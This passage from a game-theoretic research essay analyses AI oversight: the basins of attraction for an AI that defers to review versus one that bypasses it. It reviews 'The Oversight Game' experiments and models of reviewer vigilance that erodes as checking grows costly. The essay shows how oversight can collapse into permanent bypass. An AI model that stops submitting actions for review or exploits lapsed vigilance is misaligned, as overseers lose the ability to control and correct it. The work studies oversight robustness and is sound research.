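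### An exact result from the stag hunt

A game with the same dynamics gives an exact published answer for one pair of ratios. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions*, use payoffs of 5 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. They prove that the region leading to joint stag hunting covers (18 − 2√3π)/27 of the square, or about 0.264, while the remaining 0.736 leads to joint hare hunting.

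To translate this into the review game, let q be the probability that the other hunter chooses the stag. Choosing the stag earns 5q and choosing the hare earns 4q + 2(1 − q), a difference of 3q − 2. That matches Ly − d and Lx − r with L = 3 and d = r = 2, so the result applies whenever both costs equal two thirds of L. Their formula for the boundary is

p₂ = ½(1 − p₁ + √(1 + 2p₁ − 3p₁²))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hunters' probabilities of choosing the stag. Setting p₁ = 2/3 gives p₂ = 2/3, which is where the review game puts its saddle. (Their prose assigns the 2/3 to the hare, but the payoffs and the formula both assign it to the stag.)

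The two games differ in what the good outcome is worth. With a shared payoff and d = r = 2L/3, deference leaves both parties worse off than bypass. In the stag hunt, joint stag hunting gives each hunter 5 instead of 2, yet its basin covers only about a quarter of the square. This is because each hunter gets a flat 4 whenever the other chooses the stag, regardless of its own choice, and learning ignores rewards that a player cannot influence. So an arrangement can be much better for everyone and still have the smaller basin if much of the benefit goes to someone other than the party who bears the burden.

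Panageas and Piliouras also mention a use of basin size that is close to oversight. To encourage honest reports, peer-prediction schemes pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's. Later researchers compared these schemes by the size of the truthful equilibrium's basin and found that, under the replicator model, newer schemes were considerably more robust than older ones. Developers could compare review procedures the same way.

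### Estimating the basin by sampling

Most systems have no formula for the basin's boundary. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) proposed measuring the basin's volume and interpreting it as the probability that the system returns after a random disturbance, even a large one. They call this measure *basin stability*.

*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that draws N starting states from a chosen probability distribution, runs the system from each until its destination is clear, and counts the number M that reach the attractor. The fraction M/N estimates the true value S with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/N), however many dimensions the system has. For the review game with L = 0.8, 500 starting states would give 85 per cent with a standard error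 of about 1.6 percentage points.

The method is weaker when the dangerous region is small. If one start in a thousand leads to permanent bypass, a sample of 500 misses that region about three times in five. Schultz and colleagues note that the sample size must grow in proportion to 1/S to give a useful relative error for a small basin.

Schultz and colleagues also tested the method on basins with complicated shapes. For a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, changing the computer's rounding precision changed where individual starting points ended up but barely affected each basin's overall share. The method failed for *riddled* basins, in which every point has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it. Its estimates for these basins varied by up to 50 per cent depending on the precision. The researchers recommend repeating the calculation at lower precision and comparing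 the change in the estimate with the sampling error.

Sampling takes little compute when the system is described by equations. For a real oversight arrangement, each sample would be a training run with human reviewers adapting alongside it, and nobody is likely to pay for 500 such runs. Simulated reviewers reduce the cost, but the estimate depends on how well they imitate people who get tired or learn from colleagues.

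An alternative is to prove that some part of the square is safe. In the review game, both x and y increase wherever x is above r/L and y is above d/L, so a path that enters this rectangle never leaves it and ends at deference. With L = 0.8, the rectangle covers 55 per cent of the square, compared with 85 per cent for the whole basin. The general version of this argument uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every path towards the equilibrium. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, explain that if such a function stays below a fixed level in a bounded region, and falls everywhere there except at the equilibrium, the region belongs to the basin. In their example, two bidders spend resources to win a prize, and using squared distance from the equilibrium as the function proves that a disc of radius 1/3 around it lies in the basin. Starting points outside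 the disc may also be safe. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes that Lyapunov methods are usually inefficient in high dimensions and give conservative bounds.

### Which starting points to count

The 85 per cent figure depends on giving every point in the square equal weight. Panageas and Piliouras also use equal weights, because they want to assume no knowledge of the players' initial beliefs, and they note that their methods work for any other distribution. In oversight, people usually know quite a lot about where the system starts.

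In the L = 0.8 case, suppose a developer starts with a model that defers less than 10 per cent of the time, with every value in that range equally likely, and knows nothing about the reviewers. Only 37 per cent of these starts lead to deference. If half the reviewers are diligent, the model has to defer at least 8.6 per cent of the time at the start to reach deference. If instead deference is already established, and lapses never take the model's deference or the reviewers' diligence below 40 per cent, every start leads back to deference. With the same payoffs and learning rules, the probability of success is 37, 85 or 100 per cent, depending on which starts are counted.

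Menck and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest combining basin stability with a non-uniform distribution of disturbances. Schultz and colleagues make the distribution part of the definition and say it should express which disturbances are relevant and how likely each one is. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) considers sampling only from states that the system can reach in practice, and also draws some of the system's parameters at random. In the review game, that would mean drawing L as well as the starting point. If L were equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, a uniform draw of the starting point would lead to deference about 67 per cent of the time.

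What counts as a uniform draw also depends on the variables used to describe the AI. Its tendency to defer can be described by a probability or by the logarithm of the odds, neither of which is inherently more neutral, and a draw that is uniform on one scale is far from uniform on the other.

Developers can also partly choose where the system starts. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that small differences can determine which basin a coupled system of people and AI settles into, and that the timing, scale and interface of a deployment may affect which one. They support this with general models of tipping points, not with measurements of AI deployments. In the review game, at least, a developer can place the system well inside the basin without changing any payoff, either by training the model to defer before release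 or by starting with a small team of diligent reviewers.

A system may go through a bad period before it reaches full deference. If L = 0.8 and the system starts with the AI deferring 10 per cent of the time and half the reviewers diligent, it ends at full deference. But reviewing is worthwhile only once the AI defers in more than 3/8 of cases, so the share of diligent reviewers first falls to about 25 per cent, as calculated from the conserved quantity K. Ordinary basin stability counts this start as a success. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues) generalises the measure to also reflect what happens on the way back, including how long the return takes. A version for oversight could count a start as safe only if the total harm before recovery stays under some limit.

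### Speed of recovery and distance to the boundary

The eigenvalues at the deference corner are easier to measure than the basin. An evaluator could estimate them by causing a few small lapses and timing how quickly each party recovers. But two systems that recover at the same speed can have very different basins. With L = 3 and d = r = 2, both eigenvalues are −1 and deference attracts 26 per cent of the square. With L = 1.5 and d = r = 0.5, both are still −1, but the game is the mirror image of the first and deference attracts 74 per cent.

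Menck and colleagues give an example from ecology. In a simple model of the Amazon, rainforest grows back only if tree cover exceeds a critical level, because trees produce much of the rain they need. A drier climate raises this level and so shrinks the forest's basin. But the forest's rate of recovery from small disturbances stays the same until the forest state disappears, so there is no slowdown in recovery, which is a standard early warning of collapse.

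Menck and colleagues found a similar conflict between linear stability and basin size in networks of 100 coupled oscillators. The basin stability of the synchronised state fell exponentially as the wiring became more random, even though the usual eigenvalue criterion implies that synchrony is easiest to maintain in randomly wired networks. Real power grids and nervous systems are more regular than the eigenvalue criterion alone would favour, and Menck and colleagues conjecture that the need for a large basin explains this.

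The local test can also make the safe basin seem smaller than it is. As L falls towards 0.3 in the review game, the reviewers' rate of recovery falls to zero, but the basin still covers about 19 per cent of the square just before the deference equilibrium disappears.

*Distance to the nearest boundary* measures the smallest disturbance that could cause a permanent change. It suits an analyst who worries about worst cases and cannot assign probabilities. In the review game it ranks the cases in much the same order as volume does, but it also shows which directions of disturbance are dangerous. If every reviewer stays diligent, the AI returns to deference from any lapse that leaves it deferring at least occasionally, and the reviewers likewise recover if the AI always defers. Simultaneous lapses are more dangerous. With d = r = 2L/3, both parties can slip by up to a third together and still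 recover, although the basin covers only 26 per cent of the square. A tight deadline that makes reviewers careless and also rewards the AI for skipping review is therefore worse than either pressure alone.

With more variables, distance and volume can give conflicting estimates of a basin's size. *Basins with tentacles* (2021) examines a ring of 83 oscillators that has many stable patterns. For each pattern, the researchers pushed the system in many random directions and recorded how far it had to go to leave the basin. These distances were inconsistent with the basin sizes estimated by uniform sampling. Tentacles are parts of a basin that extend far from the attractor, so many distant random starts may lead to a pattern even though a small push can dislodge it. Distance is also hard to use because, according to Menck and colleagues, nobody can identify the single direction that matters most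 in a system with many variables. An AI system together with its reviewers has far more than two variables, so agreement between the measures in the review game is weak evidence that they agree in practice.

### Repeated mistakes and the very long run

Volume and distance both describe the response to a single disturbance. But reviewers and models make mistakes continually, and enough mistakes at once can carry the system across the separatrix. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990 to analyse this. A state is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time the system spends there does not vanish as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

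*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies finite populations whose members mostly move towards the more successful strategy but sometimes make mistakes. In symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the long-run outcome is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one.

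The calculation compares how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. Suppose twenty copies of an AI face twenty reviewers, with L = 0.8, d = 0.1 and r = 0.3. Each usually plays the best reply to the other side's recent behaviour, but makes a mistake with probability ε. If everyone is at bypass, deferring becomes worthwhile once more than an eighth of the reviewers are reviewing, which takes three mistakes. If everyone is at deference, the way out that takes the fewest mistakes is for 13 of the 20 AI copies to bypass review at once, which makes rubber-stamping the best reply. As ε shrinks, the probability of leaving deference, on the order of ε¹³, becomes negligible compared with the probability of leaving bypass, on the order of ε³, so the system spends almost all its time at deference.

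In general, deference wins this comparison exactly when L is greater than d + r. Its basin covers more than half the square under the same condition, so basin volume and stochastic stability rank the two equilibria in the same order. However, the size of the advantage depends on the measure. At L = 0.41, deference's basin covers only slightly more than half the square, but stochastic stability assigns deference all of the long-run probability if the populations are large enough for the mistake counts to differ.

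The system may also never reach the long run. With ε at 1 per cent, the chance that at least three of twenty reviewers review by mistake in the same round is about one in a thousand, so a system stuck at bypass might escape fairly soon. With 200 reviewers, escape would take at least 26 mistakes in the same round, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁰. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) repeats a point from earlier work by the economist Glenn Ellison, that switching between equilibria can take an extremely long time. Over any realistic period, a large population follows the deterministic equations closely and stays in the basin where it started.

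Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, ties stability to these waiting times. His *radius* is the number of mistakes needed to leave a state's basin, and his *coradius* is the largest number needed to reach it from anywhere else. If the radius is larger, the state is the long-run outcome, and the coradius limits how long the system takes to get there. In the example above they are 13 and 3. Ellison also shows that change is much faster when it can pass through intermediate steady states, each a few mistakes from the last. Oversight might well have such steps. A team could go from reviewing everything to reviewing only expensive actions, and then to only what the AI flags. Each step needs few lapses, even if nobody would have moved from full review to none at once.

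The mistake-counting argument assumes that mistakes are independent and equally common everywhere, and both assumptions fit AI poorly. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a single bad update can make all twenty bypass review together, replacing the 13 separate mistakes the argument counts. Mistakes are also rarer at bypass, because reviewers whom the AI never consults have few occasions to experiment with reviewing. If mistakes there had probability ε⁵ instead of ε, the probability of leaving bypass would be on the order of ε¹⁵. That is smaller than the probability of leaving deference, which would still be on the order of ε¹³, so bypass would become the long-run outcome.

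### The same payoffs with a different learner

Every basin figure so far assumes that both parties follow the replicator equations at equal speed. The separatrix moves if one of them learns faster. If the AI learns much faster than the reviewers, y barely changes before the AI settles into always deferring (if y is above d/L) or never deferring (if y is below it). The separatrix is then almost a horizontal line at d/L, and the basin of deference covers about 1 − d/L of the square. If the reviewers learn much faster, the separatrix is almost a vertical line at r/L, and the basin covers about 1 − r/L.

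With L = 0.4, d = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the safe basin covers from 25 to 75 per cent of the square, depending only on which party adapts faster. It is larger when the party with the lower cost learns faster. Ordinary gradient training would also shift the boundary.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic calculation, in which the learners have memory and use value estimates as practical algorithms do. It concerns cooperation between two reinforcement learners, not deference. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each remembers only whether both cooperated in the previous round, so each has four possible strategies, giving 16 possible pairs. For a middle range of patience, the game has two equilibria. In one, both always defect, and in the other, both play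 Grim Trigger, which means cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting otherwise.

Martucci and colleagues compare two ways of updating. Under hard updates, a learner that revises its strategy switches straight to the best reply it has found. Under soft updates, it moves its value estimates only part of the way towards the new ones. Both have the same equilibria. The cooperative equilibrium attracts exactly 1/4 of random starts under hard updates. Under soft updates, they prove that the share is between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs, the learning rate and other settings.

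The mechanism is clearest when one learner always defects and the other plays Grim Trigger. Each learner's best reply is to adopt the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. With hard updates, each is equally likely to switch first. With soft updates, a learner switches only after its estimated advantage for its current action has shrunk to zero. How soon that happens depends on the starting estimate and on how strongly the new evidence favours the other action. If the evidence for switching to cooperation is stronger, the defector usually switches first. In simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, the probability of reaching cooperation from this start rose towards 1 as the learners became very patient and explored very little. With less favourable payoffs, soft updates made defection more likely than hard updates did.

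The bounds of 1/16 and 3/4 cover all the settings that have two equilibria, so they don't mean that any single change in learning rate moves the basin across the whole range. Martucci and colleagues narrow the range for very patient learners who explore little, under one further condition on the payoffs. The cooperative share is then above the hard-update figure of 1/4 and at most 11/16.

They also note that recent work has proved that common learning rules converge locally to strict equilibria in a wide class of repeated games, but the size of the basins remains an open problem. For oversight, this means a developer can't reuse a basin estimate from one training method for another, even if the rewards, the reviewers and the set of equilibria stay the same. Noise in training also matters. In earlier work on the same kind of prisoner's dilemma, which Martucci and colleagues cite, learning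 from small batches of experience roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation compared with the noiseless equations.

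## Shared rewards as a way to make learning converge on deference

The review game has no cycles because both parties receive the same payoff. A developer who can choose the rewards could use this property by giving an AI and its overseer a shared reward and letting each improve independently.

### A function that learning climbs

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined *potential games* in 1996. A game has a *potential* if there is a single function Φ of everyone's behaviour that changes, whenever one player changes strategy alone, by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A shared payoff is its own potential. In the review game, deferring costs d, reviewing costs r, and the two together prevent a loss of L, so the potential is

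Φ(x, y) = Lxy − dx − ry

The slopes of Φ in the x and y directions are the two parties' incentives, Ly − d and Lx − r. Under the replicator equations,

dΦ/dt = x(1 − x)(Ly − d)² + y(1 − y)(Lx − r)²

Neither term can be negative, so Φ rises until the system reaches a rest point. The system cannot cycle, because a cycle would return Φ to an earlier value.

The inspection game has no exact potential function. With two parties and two strategies each, such a function exists only if each party's behaviour changes the other's incentive by the same amount and in the same direction. Both effects equal L in the review game, but they are 4 and −4 in the inspection game.

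*Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (Sandholm, 1997) proves a general version for large populations. The potential rises under any learning rule that makes growth rates correlate positively with payoffs, which rules out closed orbits and chaos. If players also eventually take up any available improvement, every isolated local maximum of the potential is asymptotically stable. The replicator dynamics violate this second condition only where a strategy has died out. Panageas and Piliouras add that in some classes of potential games, all but a negligible set of starting points lead to stable equilibria, so learning almost never ends at a saddle.

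But a local maximum of Φ attracts nearby behaviour even if there is a higher one elsewhere. With L = 0.8, d = 0.1 and r = 0.3, Φ is 0.4 at deference with review, 0 at bypass with rubber-stamping, and about −0.04 at the saddle between them. Parties who start in the bypass basin end at 0, although both could have had 0.4. A shared reward ensures that they finish no worse off than they started, but it doesn't ensure that the AI defers.

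Some learning rules do favour the highest peak of the potential. Under *logit response*, players mostly choose their best reply but sometimes explore. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, note that as exploration becomes rare in a potential game, the outcomes that remain likely in the long run are those that maximise the potential. In the review game, that outcome is deference whenever L exceeds d + r, which matches the earlier result from counting mistakes. Players can take just as long to reach deference as they did there.

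The argument against cycling also assumes small steps. Suppose the AI defers while the human rubber-stamps, and both then switch at once to their best replies, so that the AI bypasses and the human reviews. At the next update they switch back, and they can repeat this forever. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, prove that a standard learning rule with a large step size can cycle or become chaotic even in a potential game with two players and two options. A rule that differs only in how it turns costs into weights always converges.

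### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies potential games to deference. At each step, a pretrained agent whose behaviour stays fixed proposes an action. The AI player then chooses to *play* (act without permission) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

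The human therefore cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the AI's incentive to defer, and they acknowledge that safety then depends on the AI submitting voluntarily. They intend the model to describe gradual loss of control through misplaced trust or overload, not an AI that deliberately subverts its overseers.

Because the interaction has many steps, the potential has to track long-run value. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a *Markov potential game* as one in which, whenever one player changes its policy, its expected discounted reward and the potential change by the same amount, from every starting state. They prove that if each player independently follows the gradient of its own value, the players reach an approximate equilibrium. The bound on the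 number of updates is proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with sampled ones, where ε is the most that any player could still gain by deviating. The equilibrium need not be the best one. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) reports that ordinary policy gradient can converge very slowly, which matters if the AI acts unsupervised in the meantime.

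In a Markov potential game, the AI's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. Overman and Bayati add an *ask-burden* assumption that the human's separate term never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no private benefit from being asked.

Under their Theorem 1, an AI that switches from ask to play in one state cannot lower the human's value if the switch does not lower its own. The AI's separate term depends only on the human, so any gain to the AI must come from Φ. The human receives the same gain, plus a change in the human's separate term that is assumed to be non-negative. A further theorem extends this to a sequence of switches, each of which benefits the AI. The human's policy stays fixed throughout, so the result does not cover a human who adapts as the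 AI asks less.

Theorem 1 shows that the human's value is protected as deference declines, but not that learning converges on deference. The review game satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions. If every human rubber-stamps, an AI that stops deferring raises the shared payoff from −0.1 to 0. The switch benefits the human, as the theorem guarantees, but it leads to permanent bypass, where both receive 0 instead of 0.4.

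Theorem 2 assumes a shared reward with a penalty λ for each unsafe action, a cost for each ask and a cost for each act of overseeing. If some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among safe policies, meaning that neither player can lower the cost by changing policy alone while keeping the pair safe. The theorem does not cover deviations that make the pair unsafe, and it does not establish whether learning reaches this equilibrium.

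With one step, this reward reproduces the review game, where L is λ times the probability that the proposed action is unsafe. Always playing and always trusting therefore remains an equilibrium however large λ is. Overman and Bayati also prove, under a further condition, that a large enough λ makes every global maximum of the potential safe. But raising λ shrinks the basin of the unsafe local maximum without ever removing it.

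### Training two players to ask and oversee

The first experiment used a grid called Lavaland. The pretrained agent had learned an efficient route across the grid, and Overman and Bayati then placed lava at three points along that route. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system made a random move that avoided lava, as if the human could recognise danger but did not know the task. The AI and the human learned by independent policy gradient for 5,000 iterations. The penalty was 50 for entering lava, and 0.1 each time the AI asked or the human oversaw.

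The violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 iterations, while asking and overseeing each fell from about 50 per cent of steps to 28.2 per cent. The only baseline is the pretrained agent acting alone, and its route crosses all three lava regions. Overman and Bayati do not report how many seeds (independent training runs) they used for this experiment.

The second experiment uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants that operate software tools. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 converted 144 ToolEmu tasks into small decision graphs, each with about ten states and two risky decisions. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the AI and the human. Each copy had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, and learned by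 policy gradient from the shared reward for up to 200 iterations. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3, and a risky step without review usually carried a penalty of 18 to 50.

Overman and Bayati report ten runs with different seeds:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | about 85% | about 99% |
| Human model oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
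| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human model oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Average reward on 30 held-out tasks | about −20 | +8.4 |

Overman and Bayati say in the abstract that the method reduces safety violations, but they give no violation count for ToolEmu and have no trained baseline. Judging by the final rates, at most about 1 per cent of risky steps went without review. For the smart-lock task, they calculate expected rewards of about +21 for selective oversight, −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking. They call the ten runs "successful" but don't say whether any others failed.

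Neither experiment disturbed a trained pair to see whether it recovered, or deliberately varied the starting rates. The ToolEmu training replaced a tenth of the actions with random ones, and learning still worked despite these small, continual lapses. This is modest evidence of local stability, but it doesn't show how large the basin of attraction is.

The starting points were also favourable. At the smart lock's second decision, a step without review has a 75 per cent chance of losing 40, so L is 30, and the costs of asking and overseeing are each a tenth of L. If this decision is treated as a single-step review game, its saddle is at 10 per cent asking and 10 per cent overseeing. Even for the mildest risks in the tasks, the saddle is only at about a third. The models started at about 85 per cent, probably because their prompts told them to ask or oversee when a step was risky or ambiguous.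 In Lavaland, the penalty for entering lava is 500 times the penalty for asking, so the saddle is at about 0.2 per cent for a step that leads straight into lava.

The single-step calculation suits ToolEmu fairly well because the training credited each decision only with its immediate reward. The convergence theorem of Leonardos and colleagues assumes gradients of long-run value, so it does not cover this training. A more informative run would start both models at, say, 2 per cent on the smart lock's second decision. The calculation predicts they would then stop asking and overseeing altogether.

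### When the rewards are not quite shared

A small private incentive does not necessarily bring back cycling. If the AI in the review game earns an extra b whenever it bypasses, the game still has a potential, Lxy − (d + b)x − ry, so b has the same effect as an equal increase in d, the payoff the AI loses by deferring. With L = 0.8, raising b from 0 to 0.4 reduces the share of the square that leads to deference from about 85 per cent to exactly half. The human's payoffs have not changed, and bypass still lowers the human's payoff by 0.4. Once b exceeds 0.7, deference is no longer an equilibrium.

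Over many steps, a game with even private costs of this kind generally has no exact potential, because each player's behaviour affects which situations the other meets and how often the other incurs a cost. Overman and Bayati prove an approximate version of Theorem 1 for players whose rewards each differ from a common one by at most κ per step. If the AI gains by switching from ask to play, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. They also ran Lavaland with private costs of 0.05 for asking and 0.5 for overseeing. The players again reached zero violations, and the AI asked at about 40 per cent of steps while the human oversaw at about 32 per cent.

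The theorem explains little of that success. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it allows the human to lose up to 200, four times the penalty for entering lava. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) bounds such a game's distance from an exact potential game by 2κ/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for the same values. Both are worst-case bounds, and the actual loss and distance may be far smaller.

In games without a potential, a tiny change in payoffs can determine whether players reach equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues give two games that differ in a single payoff, which is slightly positive in one and slightly negative in the other. Players who improve one at a time reach equilibrium in the first game and cycle forever in the second. But if a game with h combinations of strategies has incentives within δ of a potential game's, such players end up where nobody can gain more than δh by changing strategy alone.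 In the review game with L = 0.8, this guarantees that they settle at one of the two equilibria if δ is below 0.1. With L = 0.32, the guarantee requires δ below 0.02. So when review prevents little harm, even slight private incentives can void the guarantee, and it doesn't favour deference over bypass for either value of L.

Overman and Bayati accept that their assumptions can be restrictive and treat them as specifications for a designer to meet. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* likewise describes rewards designed so that "cooperation is the natural outcome". These specifications can be hard to meet without identical rewards. In their other example, the human can only approve an action or shut the system down, and the penalty for consultation applies only to the human's reward. They describe this as a Markov potential game, but they assume the potential exists when proving the ask-burden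 condition. In a single-step version, an exact potential exists only if both players value the proposed action equally.

Developers can write a model's reward, but they have much less control over what a human reviewer cares about. In both experiments the "human" was a trained policy with an assigned reward, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. If L = 0.8 and r = 0.3, deference with review stays an equilibrium only if the reviewer cares about at least 37.5 per cent of the harm that review prevents. Sandholm points out that a planner can use payments to create a potential, and an employer could similarly pay reviewers for each harmful action they stop. But the employer would need to know which stopped actions were harmful, and would often have to rely on the reviewers to find out.

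## Costly checking and the rise and fall of vigilance

Paying reviewers for each harmful action they stop has another drawback, because they have almost nothing to stop when the AI behaves well. Checks that find nothing look like wasted effort, so overseers check less. Unsafe behaviour then becomes advantageous again and spreads. The resulting harm leads either overseers to check more or people to stop using the system. In the inspection game, this feedback produced closed orbits, so neither party's behaviour ever settled. Overseers in that game could not stop using the AI or build up trust in it, but some newer models allow both.

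### Users who check and developers who cut corners

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust as a decision to check less. A user and an AI developer interact over several rounds, and the developer supplies either a safe or an unsafe system throughout. Safety costs the developer c. An unsafe developer whose system people adopt pays a penalty v. Each check costs the user ε. Users have five strategies:

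- *Always adopt* means using the system in every round without checking.
- *Never adopt* means staying away from it.
- *Tit-for-tat* users adopt at first, check every round, and stop using the system once they find it unsafe.
- *Trusters* start the same way, but after a run of safe rounds they keep adopting and check only occasionally. If a check finds unsafe behaviour, they return to tit-for-tat.
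- *Distrusters* also start with tit-for-tat, but after a run of unsafe rounds they stay away and check only occasionally for improvement.

In the simulations, adoption is worth 4 to the developer, and a safe system is worth 4 to the user. An unsafe one is worth −0.8 to the user. The other settings are c = 0.5, v = 0.1, ten rounds, a run of three rounds before trust or distrust sets in, and a 25 per cent chance of checking after that. The average payoffs per round are then:

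| User strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Developer's payoff, safe system | Developer's payoff, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distruster | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 0.4 more than a safe one from a user who always adopts, but 3.11 less from a user who checks, because that user leaves after one round. If no one refuses to adopt, developers earn more by being safe as long as more than about 11 per cent of users check. But when developers are safe, each user does better by letting others check.

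### Which outcomes are stable

Bashir and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues of the replicator equations at each outcome in which all users behave alike and all developers behave alike. Three of these outcomes can be stable. Universal adoption of safe systems is stable only if v exceeds c. The outcome in which developers build unsafe systems and no users adopt them is stable if unsafe AI harms users. Universal adoption of unsafe systems is stable if unsafe AI benefits users and v is below c.

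When the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and unsafe AI is harmful, safe adoption and non-adoption are both attractors, and the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose v is 1 and nobody checks. Users do better by adopting when more than a sixth of developers are safe, and developers do better by being safe when more than half of users adopt. The point where both users and developers are indifferent is a saddle, as in the review game. A penalty of 0.6 also satisfies the stability condition, but it moves the saddle to 83 per cent adoption, which makes safe adoption much harder to reach.

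The condition for stable safe adoption does not involve ε, because users have stopped checking there and only the penalty deters developers from building unsafe systems. In the model, a developer pays a fine whenever a user adopts its unsafe system, whether or not the user checked it. This assumes a regulator who detects unsafe systems perfectly and at no cost. A regulator with inspection costs would be tempted, as users are, to check less.

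### What happens as checking becomes more expensive

The replicator simulations keep v at 0.1, below c, and start with equal shares of every strategy. Bashir and colleagues report that developers quickly become fully safe when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.5, the shares of safe developers and vigilant users oscillate. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and the system ends with unsafe AI that users don't adopt.

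If checking is free, the low-cost result is compatible with the stability analysis, in which safe adoption is unstable when v is below c. Users who check then earn exactly as much as those who always adopt, so any mixture with enough checkers is a rest point, but nothing restores the mixture if drift changes it. If checking costs anything, there is no stable state in which every developer is safe. Users who always adopt slowly displace those who check, and once fewer than 11 per cent check, unsafe systems spread.

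This erosion can be slow enough to look like convergence. With ε = 0.01, developers become safe within a few units of time, but the ratio of trusters to users who always adopt takes about 146 units to halve. Bashir and colleagues also report that distrusters become the most common users in the low-cost case. This is puzzling because their payoff table gives trusters a higher payoff than distrusters whenever most developers are safe.

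The payoffs also imply a mixed rest point at which about 11 per cent of users check and the rest always adopt. The share of safe developers at this point is about 93 per cent when the cost of checking, ε, is 0.1, 49 per cent when it is 0.5 and 20 per cent when it is 1. Behaviour can cycle around this point, as in the inspection game, and the averages over each cycle equal the values at the point. A higher ε therefore lowers the average share of safe developers but leaves the average amount of checking unchanged. Bashir and colleagues rule out the rest point for ε = 0.5, using a condition that holds only when unsafe AI benefits users. They link the oscillations to a different point, which exists only if v is at least c.

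The cost of checking also determines whether harm leads users to check again. At a cost of 0.5, distrusters do better than all other users when between 8 and 49 per cent of developers are safe, so checking has time to recover as safety declines. At a cost of 1, the range is only 16 to 20 per cent. Tit-for-tat users and trusters then always do worse than users who never check, because a check costs more than the 0.72 per round it can save. When developers become unsafe, most users do better to leave than to start checking.

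Non-adoption is an attractor in all three simulations, including the one that oscillates. Every run starts from equal shares, so the simulations don't show how large its basin of attraction is.

### Small populations and learners that explore

Bashir and colleagues also study populations of 100 users and 100 developers who copy more successful peers, with occasional random changes of strategy. Trusters and distrusters together dominate when checking costs less than about 0.2. Adoption falls as the cost rises, but at every cost it is higher than in a version of the model without these two strategies. With a penalty of 1, most users always adopt and most developers are safe. The method assumes random changes are so rare that each population nearly always uses a single strategy, so it cannot represent a lasting mixture in which a minority of users check.

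The Q-learning simulations do allow such mixtures. Each of the 100 users and 100 developers keeps a running estimate of what every strategy earns and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random. With a learning rate of 0.05 and 1 per cent random choices, enough trusters remain at a checking cost of 1 to keep many developers safe. Safety declines when the checking cost is 1.5 and collapses when it is 2.

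More exploration keeps considerably more developers safe. When 10 per cent of choices are random, 56 per cent of developers remain safe even at a cost of 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so random choice alone keeps about 6 per cent of users checking, over half of what is needed to make safety the better strategy for developers. Faster learning has the opposite effect, because users abandon checking sooner. With a learning rate of 0.2, every developer is unsafe at a cost of 1.5, and with exploration cut to 0.1 per cent, the collapse occurs at a cost of 1. An organisation could apply the same idea by assigning some checks at random, so that they continue even when reviewers see no reason for them.

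### When the AI is the one that adapts

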